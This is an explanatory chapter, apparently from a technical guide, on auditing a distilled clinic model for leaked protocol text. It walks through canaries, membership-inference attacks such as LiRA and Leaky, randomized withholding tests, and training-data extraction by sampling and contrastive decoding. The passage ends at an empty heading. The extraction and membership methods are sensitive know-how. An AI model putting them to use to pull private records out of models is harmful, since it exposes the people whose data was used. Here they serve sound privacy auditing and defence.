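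The clinic can reduce these problems by making its canaries as much like real facts as possible. An invented reset code should sit in a protocol of normal length, come up in about as many questions as a real extension number, and have its answers shuffled among the other 50,000. The clinic can then compare the two kinds of fact using the probability margins from its closed-book probes. If the student's margin over the control is about the same for real extensions as for invented codes that appeared equally often, the canaries are a fair stand-in for short numbers. They would still be a poor guide to a rule such as the check by a second nurse, because the student can learn the rule in many wordings and there is no list of 999 equally plausible alternatives to rank it against.

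Invented protocols also carry a small practical risk, since a nurse might find one and look for the machine it describes. The clinic can avoid this by planting canaries only in the copy of the store that the teacher reads, not the copy that staff search.

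## Membership inference on a distilled student

Membership inference uses a student's behaviour to try to determine whether it was trained on a particular record, such as a staff question about the vaccine fridge and the answer to it. Unlike a canary, the record doesn't have to be planted before training, so a clinic can still try the test after training its student. But the fridge protocol wasn't drawn at random from a thousand equally likely ones, as a canary can be, so the tester needs another way to judge how a clean model would have behaved.

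### Low loss and what to compare it with

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so the simplest test flags any record with an unusually low loss. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The test was right 60% of the time, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% came from the training half. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the training pictures.

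The test fails because some records are easy for any model to predict. Most language models give a high probability to advice about washing hands for 20 seconds, whether or not they trained on the clinic's version of it. The tester needs to know how low the model's loss on this record would be if it had not trained on it.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates this with control models. The tester trains many of them on random subsets of similar data, so that about half include the record and half do not, and fits a normal curve to the losses in each group. For a model with loss $\ell$ on the record, the score is

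$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in the group with the record (in) and the group without it (out).

Suppose control models have an average loss of 1.2 on the fridge record if they trained on it and 1.8 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the student's loss is 1.3, the likelihood ratio is about 20, meaning that loss is 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the record as from one that did not. For a hand-washing record, the averages might be 0.40 and 0.45, with the same standard deviation. A student loss of 0.40 on this record is much lower than the loss on the fridge record, but the ratio is only 1.03, which is almost no evidence that the student trained on it.

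At low false-positive rates, LiRA caught about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely regard it as the best attack of its kind at very low false-positive rates. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less compute and needs only control models that never trained on the record. This version suits the clinic because its control students meet that requirement.

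### Tests that detect a date

To set a threshold and measure false alarms, a tester also needs records that the model certainly did not train on. Many researchers have used texts published after the model's training cutoff. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets assembled after a model's release, using a classifier based only on which words each text contained, with no access to the model. In all six, the supposed training texts differed strongly from the others. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), classifiers of this sort outperformed the attacks themselves. Dates are the most obvious difference between the two sets, but small differences in collection method can also be enough to distinguish them. Even when the sets match on average, their unusual texts may be easy to tell apart.

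The clinic would make this mistake if it used this year's new protocols as its unused records. The new protocols name newer drugs and may follow a new template, so a test could separate them from the old ones even if the student had learned nothing from the old ones.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* also argues that an outsider who accuses the developer of a commercial model cannot know the test's false positive rate, because they cannot retrain the model without the disputed text. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts does not solve the problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. A staff newsletter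 that quotes a protocol could mislead the clinic in the same way.

Better datasets have been slow to arrive. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recently proposed text and image benchmarks and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such differences by using open models with saved intermediate versions. It compares text that a model trained on before a given point with text scheduled for later in the same shuffled data.

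In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late training stage of OLMo 2, an open one-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. They first matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to add to the training data and which to leave out. The institute's published model was a nearly perfect control because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

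Exposure to a document left a measurable trace, but it was usually too faint to identify individual documents. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised the probability of each token in the inserted document by about 2% relative to the change in its partner, which was not inserted. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But with one threshold for all documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its AUROC was 0.767. No method without a control model had an AUROC above 0.566. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 31%. Short forum posts were much easier to identify than research papers.

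*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks perform poorly. A text seen once among billions has little effect on the model, and texts left out of training overlap heavily with those included. The first reason applies less to a distilled student, which typically makes several passes over a small training set, but the second applies fully to a corpus of protocols written from one template.

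### Withholding protocols at random

The clinic can run the coin-flip experiment on its own store. Before the teacher reads anything, the clinic matches 200 pairs of protocols by department, length and date, and flips a coin to decide which protocol from each pair goes into the store that the teacher searches. The 1,600 unpaired protocols also go in, and the other 200 stay out. The finished student can still search all 2,000 protocols in service, so staff keep access to every protocol.

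After training, the clinic scores both protocols in each pair and averages the 200 differences. If using a protocol had no effect on its score, the coin flips alone would have determined the sign of each difference. The clinic can therefore flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one. This gives a valid p-value whatever the protocols' dates or topics, and it requires only one student. Control models still help by removing noise, but the test is valid without them.

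Protocols that share facts, such as the twelve that list extension 4417, should be included or withheld together. Otherwise a withheld protocol may appear to have been used because the student learned the same facts from an included one.

The clinic also has to decide whether to train the student on questions about the withheld protocols. Dropping these questions is simplest, but the student could then score higher on the used protocols partly because it practised questions about them. To isolate the effect of the documents, the clinic can keep the questions and have the teacher answer them from decoy versions of the withheld protocols. Either way, someone should write the test questions and answers for all 400 protocols in one batch before any coin is flipped, because a later batch could differ in style.

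Randomly withholding some protocols gives a better test than only comparing the used ones with a control model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model had seen thousands of research papers, which raised the log-probability even of papers that neither model had trained on, by 0.042 per token. Papers in the training data rose by only a further 0.023. Without withheld papers, a tester would have mistaken the whole increase for evidence that the papers had been used.

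Comparing the scores of used and withheld protocols doesn't reveal general patterns the student learned from the store. If the student has learned that all the clinic's extensions begin with 44, both sets of scores rise, but the difference between them doesn't. To detect such patterns, the clinic still needs a control that learned from none of the store.

### An older warning about distillation

Some developers have used distillation as a privacy measure, reasoning that a student cannot leak records it was never trained on. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this with small models in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They trained teachers on private records, used the teachers to label a separate set of examples, and trained students on those labels. They then attacked the students with a version of LiRA, training and distilling a separate teacher for each control.

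On average, the students leaked less than their teachers, but distillation protected some records much less than others. For one image in 20, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points after distillation. On two other datasets, it fell by less than 5 and less than 4 points for the same share of records. Average results can therefore hide a few records that remain almost as exposed as they were before distillation.

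A teacher's predictions on some records can also reveal whether it was trained on another. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a model had been trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only its predictions on ten other pictures, eight of which did not show birds. The most informative of those eight had similar red colouring, and training on the parrot had raised the probability of the label "bird" for them. Leakage was worse when the teacher's and student's data shared near-duplicates. Lowering the temperature reduced it somewhat, which is consistent with Behrens and Zdeborová's soft-label experiments.

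In these experiments, the private records were in the teacher's weights, so the results apply less directly to a teacher that has the protocols only in its prompt.

### Why the reference answer gives so little away

Lu and colleagues' study is closer to the clinic's situation because its teacher receives material that the student does not. Each record consists of a question and a reference answer, and only the larger teacher model receives the answer during on-policy distillation.

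Lu and colleagues trained five students from the Qwen and Gemma families, each with roughly two to four billion weights, on each of three tasks, which gave 15 students to attack. The training sets contained 512 mathematics problems, 16,384 medical exam questions or 8,339 programming problems. The step counts and batch sizes imply about eight passes over the mathematics and programming data and four over the medical data. For each student, they tested 512 records from its training set and 512 unused records from the same dataset.

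The ordinary loss test, which scored each reference answer, achieved an AUROC of 0.516 on one mathematics student, barely above chance. This is expected because on-policy distillation changes the probabilities of tokens in text the student writes, which may never resemble the reference solution. The evidence of membership is therefore in the text the student generates.

But when Lu and colleagues had the same student write new text for each record and averaged its loss on that text, the AUROC was 0.502, close to chance. The student had learned similar habits of reasoning from other training records, so the text was probable whether or not the student had trained on the record in question. The remaining evidence was sparse, since the student gave a higher probability than all eight control models to only 7% of tokens. Among the tokens where its probability exceeded the best control's by the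 most, about 83% came from text written for training records, compared with 49% of the tokens where its probability was below the best control's.

### The Leaky score

Their attack, called Leaky, has three steps:

1. Give the student the question and the reference answer, and have it write eight new answers.
2. Remove the reference answer from the prompt. At each token of the new answers, take the student's log-probability and subtract the highest log-probability that any control model gives to the same token. The controls went through the same kind of distillation without any of the tested records.
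3. Average these gaps, counting positive ones in full and negative ones at 4% of their size.

For a record with $J$ sampled answers, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t=1}^{n_j}\max(d_{j,t},\ 0.04\,d_{j,t})$$

$$d_{j,t} = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_{j,t}) - \max_{k}\,\log p_{\text{control } k}(y_{j,t})$$

Here $y_{j,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of tokens in that answer. The maximum in the first line leaves a positive gap unchanged and shrinks a negative one to 4% of its size. All probabilities are conditional on the question and the preceding tokens, which the notation omits.

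Suppose the clinic's student writes "ring the duty pharmacist", and each word is one token:

| Token | Student's probability | Highest control probability | Gap $d$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.007 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 | −0.005 |
| duty | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.028 |
| pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 | +1.099 |

The contributions add to 1.059, so the average over four tokens is 0.26. An ordinary average of the gaps would be only 0.03, because the three small shortfalls would almost cancel the gap on the one token to which the student assigns a higher probability than every control does.

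The 4% weight on the shortfall corrects for leads that arise by chance. A student that never trained on the record will still assign some tokens a higher probability than all eight controls do, and by larger margins where the models disagree more. Suppose the log-probabilities of the student and the controls are nine independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The student's expected lead over the best control is then about $0.06\sigma$, counting a shortfall as zero, and its expected shortfall is about $1.49\sigma$, counting a lead as zero. Subtracting 4% of the shortfall therefore roughly cancels the chance lead. In the experiments, this correction raised the mean AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

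The parts of the score depend on one another. Subtracting the highest control and then averaging all gaps equally gave only 0.658. Subtracting the average of the controls instead gave 0.801. A clinic that wants a test it can explain to a regulator might reasonably settle for this simpler rule.

### Results on 15 students

Leaky outperformed all 12 existing attacks in the comparison on every student. The table gives the range over the five students for each task.

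| Task | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC, text-only access | Caught at 1% false alarms, text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.832–0.925 | 21–58% | 0.727–0.812 | 15–31% |
| Medical questions | 0.826–0.966 | 35–74% | 0.691–0.854 | 19–39% |
| Programming | 0.839–0.901 | 27–58% | 0.660–0.788 | 8–41% |

When Lu and colleagues applied existing attacks in the usual way, mostly to the reference answers, the best attack on each student averaged an AUROC of 0.614. When they applied them to Leaky's sampled text instead, the strongest attack, which used the same eight controls, averaged 0.826. Most of the improvement therefore came from using sampled text with properly trained controls, and a smaller part came from the new scoring formula. Attacks without such controls stayed close to chance on the same text. The detection rates are approximate because a 1% false-positive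 rate corresponds to only about five of 512 unused records.

The text-only version works on a student that returns no probabilities. The tester gives the student the beginning of a sampled answer, records which token it outputs next, and repeats this at every position. A match with the sampled answer counts as evidence of use when none of the controls would have output that token. Testing one record takes roughly 4,000 to 8,000 queries on average, so limiting queries would hinder the test more than hiding the probabilities.

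Lu and colleagues also reduced some of the tester's other advantages. On one mathematics student, sampling from the question alone lowered the AUROC only from 0.916 to 0.880, so the tester did not strictly need the reference answer. Controls trained on a different mathematics dataset gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 across the five students, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for controls trained on the same dataset. With one control instead of eight, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 across all 15 students. Using four controls removed most of the difference between one and eight for 14 of them.

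The used and unused records came from the same datasets, which largely avoids the problem of dates. In a separate pair of runs, the researchers replaced the student with a control model. The AUROC fell to between 0.490 and 0.533, which suggests that the test was detecting training rather than a difference between the two sets of records.

The two runs compared distillation from an ordinary larger teacher with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the untrained student that is given the reference answer. After 100 steps, the membership test had an AUROC of 0.699 and identified 15% of training records under self-distillation, compared with 0.877 and 45% with the larger teacher. Both students became easier to attack at every checkpoint after step 25. A clinic that distils a model from itself should therefore expect its training records to be harder to detect, but stopping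 training early may matter just as much.

### Adapters and added noise

Lu and colleagues tried two defences on the smallest Qwen student. In the first, they trained only a LoRA adapter. In the second, they trained the same kind of adapter with differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on an update and adds random noise. The last column shows how much distillation improved the student on a separate benchmark.

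| Task | Training | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Gain in task score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All weights | 0.916 | 42% | 5.00 |
| | LoRA | 0.646 | 10% | 2.50 |
| | LoRA with privacy noise | 0.490 | 1% | 1.67 |
| Medical questions | All weights | 0.967 | 74% | 3.98 |
| | LoRA | 0.787 | 27% | 2.46 |
| | LoRA with privacy noise | 0.504 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Programming | All weights | 0.847 | 43% | 0.57 |
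| | LoRA | 0.659 | 15% | 0.14 |
| | LoRA with privacy noise | 0.510 | 3% | 0.07 |

LoRA greatly reduced detection, but the students also learned less, so weaker training may explain some of the protection. Adding noise reduced the attack to chance but also removed almost all of the benefit on medical questions. The mathematics gains are too uncertain to rank the methods. That benchmark has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so a gain of 1.67 points is four more correct attempts out of 240.

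### What the clinic learns from a positive result

The clinic can use the test to learn whether training left traces of individual documents in the student and whether an outsider could detect them. It already knows which protocols the teacher could read, so it would learn nothing new from a verdict that the student's training used one of them. The outsider in this study has the question, the reference answer, the student's base model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for up to eight controls. A member of the public would have few of these, but a former contractor might have most of them.

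A successful attack shows only that training used the record. The student may score higher than the controls because of a turn of phrase or a reasoning step, so a high score on the fridge record doesn't mean that the student will produce 4417 when a stranger asks for the extension.

### From single records to a whole store

In Lu and colleagues' study, a record is one question with one fixed answer. A protocol reaches the clinic's student through about 25 questions, each of which may draw on a different part of it, and some protocols overlap. The protocol is therefore the natural unit to test. The clinic can compute a Leaky score for each of a protocol's test questions, average them, and compare the average with that of the protocol's withheld partner. It can train the controls on the 1,600 protocols outside the pairs.

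Published results suggest that the trace could be stronger or weaker than for a single record. Banaei and colleagues found that the average effect grew in proportion to the number of times a model trained on a document. At a 1% false alarm rate, they detected 6% of research papers after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the results at each of the higher levels come from only about 100 pairs. However, a change of form weakens the trace. When a model had trained on a paper's LaTeX source, the effect on text extracted from the PDF was only about 35% as large. The clinic's 25 answers are in the teacher's own words, so they differ from the protocol much more than the PDF text differs from the LaTeX source.

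Asking more questions about each protocol helps only up to a point. For long research papers, scoring the first 4,096 tokens instead of the first 16 raised the AUROC from 0.587 to 0.726, but scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between papers. The clinic will probably face the same limit and gain more by testing more protocols than by adding questions about each one.

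Weak evidence from many protocols can add up to a clear result. Let $d$ be the average difference between used and withheld partners, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, a one-sided test needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, $d$ was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough, even though the same scores caught under 4% of individual documents. The quality of the control made a large difference:

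| Control model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order, without the inserted documents | 0.745 | 14 |
| The model as it was before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |

The last row is for a comparison between the clinic's student and its base model. This comparison is still valid if the clinic withheld protocols at random, but it needs about six times as many pairs as one with a proper control.

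If the clinic's effect is much weaker, with $d = 0.2$, and the differences are roughly normal, a used protocol outscores its partner only 58% of the time, too rarely to judge any one protocol by its score. Over 200 pairs, the average difference would typically be about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about twice in 1,000 tries.

Pooling documents does not correct a poorly matched comparison, and adding more documents only makes the error look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 research papers with forum posts, neither of which had been used in training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

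A positive pooled result also doesn't identify the protocols responsible. The clinic can narrow them down by testing each department separately, but these smaller tests are less sensitive. With all 200 pairs, the clinic has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if used protocols outscore their partners 57% of the time. With only the pharmacy's 20 pairs, they would have to outscore their partners about 71% of the time for the same chance of detection.

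## Extracting document text from the model

Successful extraction shows that the student can reproduce text from a protocol, which a positive membership test does not. Suppose the student, with its search tool off, writes out a long paragraph of the fridge protocol. If a model that never learned from the protocols would have had almost no chance of doing the same, the clinic needs no further statistics to know that it has a problem. Most of the work in an extraction test goes into establishing that such a model would be that unlikely to produce the text.

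### Continuing a passage

The tester cuts a passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the second (the suffix). Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each part, as Borkar and colleagues did when they counted memorised web texts. The model usually decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, so a given prefix always produces the same continuation.

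How much text a tester can extract depends on where they split a passage into prefix and continuation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) moved a 100-token window through each book about 10 characters at a time to try every sentence from many starting points. Longer prefixes, up to 800 tokens, extracted more text from books the model had trained on, but the gains tapered off, and parts of most books were not extracted at any prefix length.

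The clinic's student trained on staff questions and the teacher's answers, never on the protocols themselves, so the clinic should test two sets of passages. The first takes its prefixes and suffixes from the protocols. The second uses training questions as prefixes and the teacher's answers as suffixes. The second set is needed because the student might fail to continue the protocol but still recite the teacher's answer about the fridge word for word, and that answer also contains 4417.

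### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding can miss text that a user could readily get from the model, because deployed models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first 36 tokens of the suffix were the model's top choices but the 37th was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore picked the wrong 37th token, and its output never returned to the correct text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix on each try, so a user would need about six tries on average.

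If the chance of success on one try is $q$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose the clinic's student has a $q$ of 0.002 for a sentence in the fridge protocol. A single try would almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%. About 1,500 tries would raise it to 95%.

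The clinic can calculate $q$ without running those tries by feeding the student the whole passage once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the suffix tokens. Long passages have a low $q$ even when the student has memorized them well. For example, 50 suffix tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a $q$ of only 0.5%.

Hayes and colleagues calculated $q$ for 10,000 emails in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Greedy decoding of the 2.8-billion-weight version reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes, while random sampling with unlimited tries could extract up to 9.04%. Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user would see in a few tries. For the same model, sampling took about 17 tries before the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate. Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. The one-billion-weight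 Pythia had a higher greedy rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo, but sampling extracted more text from GPT-Neo at every number of tries. A clinic that compared its student with a control by greedy decoding alone could make the same mistake.

Repeated sampling also makes coincidences more likely. A control that gives 4417 a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 tries, and a 63% chance in 10,000. So the clinic should compare the student's $q$ with the control's rather than treat one appearance of the number as proof.

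### Passage length and match rule

A longer match is better evidence because a model is less likely to guess it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff, gave it 50-token prefixes and decoded greedily.

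| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate set by the unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A capable model would produce about a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens even if it had never seen the text. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate is based on a single match, and that text turned out to be in the training data. The unseen passages were newer than the others, so they may have been somewhat harder to guess, in which case even 1.84% is too low.

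The clinic can avoid the problem of dates by using the 200 protocols that it withheld from the teacher by coin flip. It takes one passage from each, calculates $q$ and uses those values as the yardstick for a passage from a protocol that the teacher did read. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of withheld passages with a } q \text{ at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

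If none of the $N = 200$ withheld passages scores as high, $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.5%, the lowest value that 200 passages can give. If the clinic applied the same threshold to all 200 used partners, it should expect about one false alarm. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 withheld passages.

A rule that requires a 50-token match can't detect a leak of the four-digit number 4417. Length matters only because a long match is unlikely to happen by chance, and a model is also unlikely to guess an arbitrary four-digit number by chance. For short facts like this one, the probability margins from closed-book probes or the ranking of a planted canary are better measures than a word-for-word match.

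For longer passages, an exact match is often too strict, because one changed word makes the test fail. If the sampling rule allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, a passage with even one token outside that set has a $q$ of zero. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage with an exact-match probability of zero but a probability of 0.863 for a version within five token edits. For outputs of thousands of tokens, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) requires a near-copy long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. A clinic can allow small differences in wording, but it should require exact values, because five edits can turn 4417 into a different extension.

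### Memorised text that nobody could sample

Studies of books show that a model can store a corpus very unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. For Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, passages with a $q$ of at least 1% covered 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author had sued Meta. The researchers then extracted a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* by prompting the model with its first few words. Yet in a random sample from the collection that contains both books, the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages. If the clinic reports only an average over 2,000 protocols, it could overlook one that the student has stored in full.

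The researchers in that study counted a passage as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%, a threshold they chose to be cautious. In a 2026 paper, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured the threshold instead. They paired each of four books in the training data with a newer book by the same author and took the highest $q$ in the newer book as the limit of what the model could guess. The limits were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By that standard, Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

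Most of this text would never appear in practice. When $q$ is $10^{-21}$, reaching a 95% chance of success requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be generated word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if its probability is too high to be explained by guessing and someone could realistically sample it.

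The clinic needs both figures because they inform different decisions. If it runs the student on its own servers and limits each user to a few hundred queries a day, text with a $q$ of one in a billion poses little risk from ordinary sampling. A publisher whose contract forbids storing its articles in a model might still object to that text.

### Whether students inherit extractable text

The models in those experiments had trained directly on the text. Two studies have tested whether a student model inherits extractable text from its teacher, and their results appear at first to conflict.

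Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages. Each model then translated the source sentences from its training data, and a smaller student model trained on those translations. The researchers also trained baseline models of the student's size on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly than the baselines did, although the students were not trained on the originals.

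The difference was larger for what Dankers and Raunak call extractive memorisation, in which the model produces the full translation after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. In their example, the model receives the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team", cut off before any mention of football, but writes "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The share of reproduced translations that met this standard was 57% higher for students than for baselines. Both percentages are relative, so 3.4% means a student reproduced about 103 originals for every 100 a baseline reproduced.

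Borkar and colleagues found the opposite with language models. Their student had memorised 0.07% of its training texts, against 0.17% for an ordinary model of the same size. The student also memorised less than the ordinary model in two other model families, with 0.09% against 0.40% for OLMo 2 and 0.26% against 0.86% for Qwen3.

| | Dankers and Raunak | Borkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating a sentence | Continuing a web text |
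| What counts as a match | The whole translation | The next 50 tokens after a 50-token prefix |
| Training signal | The teacher's written translations | The teacher's probabilities, or its written continuations in a second experiment |
| Original wording the student saw | 18.4% of the reference translations | All of it, or about 0.33% of the suffixes in the second experiment |
| Student compared with an ordinary model | Memorised more | Memorised less |

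The fourth row probably explains much of the disagreement. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the originals exactly, so their students trained on text that distillation was supposed to hide. In Borkar and colleagues' second experiment, the teacher continued each web text from its first 50 tokens, and the student trained on the result. The teacher could reproduce the next 50 tokens for only 0.33% of the texts, so it had far less original wording to pass on.

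Translation also differs from continuing a web page, where the first 50 tokens seldom determine the next 50. A source sentence constrains its translation so much that a good translator will often produce the reference wording without having memorized it. The students translated better than the baselines, so skill may account for some of the extra 3.4%. Cutting the source short reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since "national football team" is a fair guess after the name of a country.

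Borkar and colleagues' main student trained on the original texts but still memorised less than the ordinary model. They suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to give a high probability to whatever token came next, while a student matching a teacher's probabilities can spread probability over several tokens. But their student trained on continuations written by the teacher also memorised 0.07%, so the softer signal can't be the whole reason. The signal did affect which texts the students memorised, as the student trained on the teacher's writing inherited more of the passages that only the teacher had memorised.

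The students in that study mostly memorised easy text. The main student memorised 706 texts, of which the teacher and the ordinary model had both memorised 676, and these texts were unusually predictable and compressible. Using only a text's compressed size and the teacher's loss on it, Borkar and colleagues could predict almost perfectly whether a student would memorise it, with an AUROC of 0.9998. When they removed the texts they had identified and trained again, the new student memorised four texts. The clinic could run the same check on its answers before training. The check would probably first flag standard warnings and template headings, which are the least sensitive parts of a protocol.

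The clinic's teacher has the protocol in its prompt and can quote it, so its answers could contain even more original wording than the translations did. The clinic can measure this by counting how many of the 50,000 answers contain long runs of words copied from a protocol. The student will also store wording that the teacher made up. In Dankers and Raunak's experiment, 59% of the extractively memorised translations matched the teacher's version rather than the original, so the clinic needs to include the teacher's answers among its test passages. The translation students reproduced very little where the teacher had low confidence, but this offers the clinic little reassurance because a teacher with 4417 in its prompt will be confident about it.

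### Extraction without a known passage

Prefix continuation only tests passages that the tester already has. An outside auditor may have none, and the clinic may not think to test everything it should. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, describe a method that needs no passage, which they call Contrastive Decoding Diffing. It generates text from the trained model while exaggerating whatever training changed. At each step, the score of a candidate token $x$ is

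$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{after}}(x) - \beta \log p_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before training, and $\beta$ sets the amount of exaggeration. Brzozowski and colleagues used $\beta = 1$.

Suppose the clinic's student has just written "ring extension". It gives "20" a probability of 0.10 and "44", the correct digits, a probability of 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, a token's new weight is the square of the student's probability divided by the base model's probability. The new weights are 0.1 for "20" and 2.5 for "44", so "44" goes from half as likely as "20" to 25 times as likely.

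The researchers tested four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with one billion to 32 billion weights. Other researchers had already used LoRA adapters to train each model on five sets of synthetic documents that stated false facts about a drug approval, a referendum, Roman concrete, cake baking or a programming habit. For each of the 20 combinations, the researchers generated 50 texts from five nearly empty openings, such as "The" and "In". A language model summarised the texts and, in separate runs, graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required two to four specific facts, and a 5 required at least five.

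The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 combinations, and for all 20 when a different model wrote the summaries. The recovered details included an invented 12–0 committee vote for a drug, the drug's supposed 37% reduction in patients' decline, and an oven temperature of 450°F. Brzozowski and colleagues call this verbatim recovery, though they mean names and numbers rather than passages of text. Comparison with the base model made the most difference for the largest model, raising its average grade from 1.82 to 3.49.

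The main limit for the clinic is that its individual facts are rarely repeated. Each of these models had trained on documents about one subject that repeated the same few facts. A fictional chemist planted in the concrete story, for example, appeared in 98.9% of that set's documents, while extension 4417 comes up in about five of the clinic's 50,000 answers, or 0.01%. Fifty short texts could hardly cover 10,000 facts, so the method would be more likely to recover the clinic's name, its most common warnings and the layout of its answers.

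The method can also exclude weakly stored facts. To keep the output readable, it drops any token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the trained model. If the trained model gives "44" a probability of 0.01 and another token 0.3, "44" cannot appear, however much training raised its probability. For the largest model, removing this cut-off and setting $\beta$ to 2 raised the average grade to 4.36.

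A detail's frequency in the recovered texts is a poor guide to its frequency in the training data. The model that wrote the synthetic documents reused an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, across unrelated subjects. In four of the five sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and 14% to 48% of the recovered texts. In the cake set, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the recovered texts, which the researchers could not explain. The clinic should therefore check every recovered detail against its store before counting it as a leak.

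The tester also needs both models' output probabilities, which the clinic has and an outsider usually does not. Comparing the student with its base model shows everything that distillation changed, including a concise style. The clinic could instead compare the student with the decoy-trained control, which would cancel out their shared style and make the numbers easier to see. This variation seems sensible, but the published experiments compared each model only with its base.

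### Matches that are not leaks

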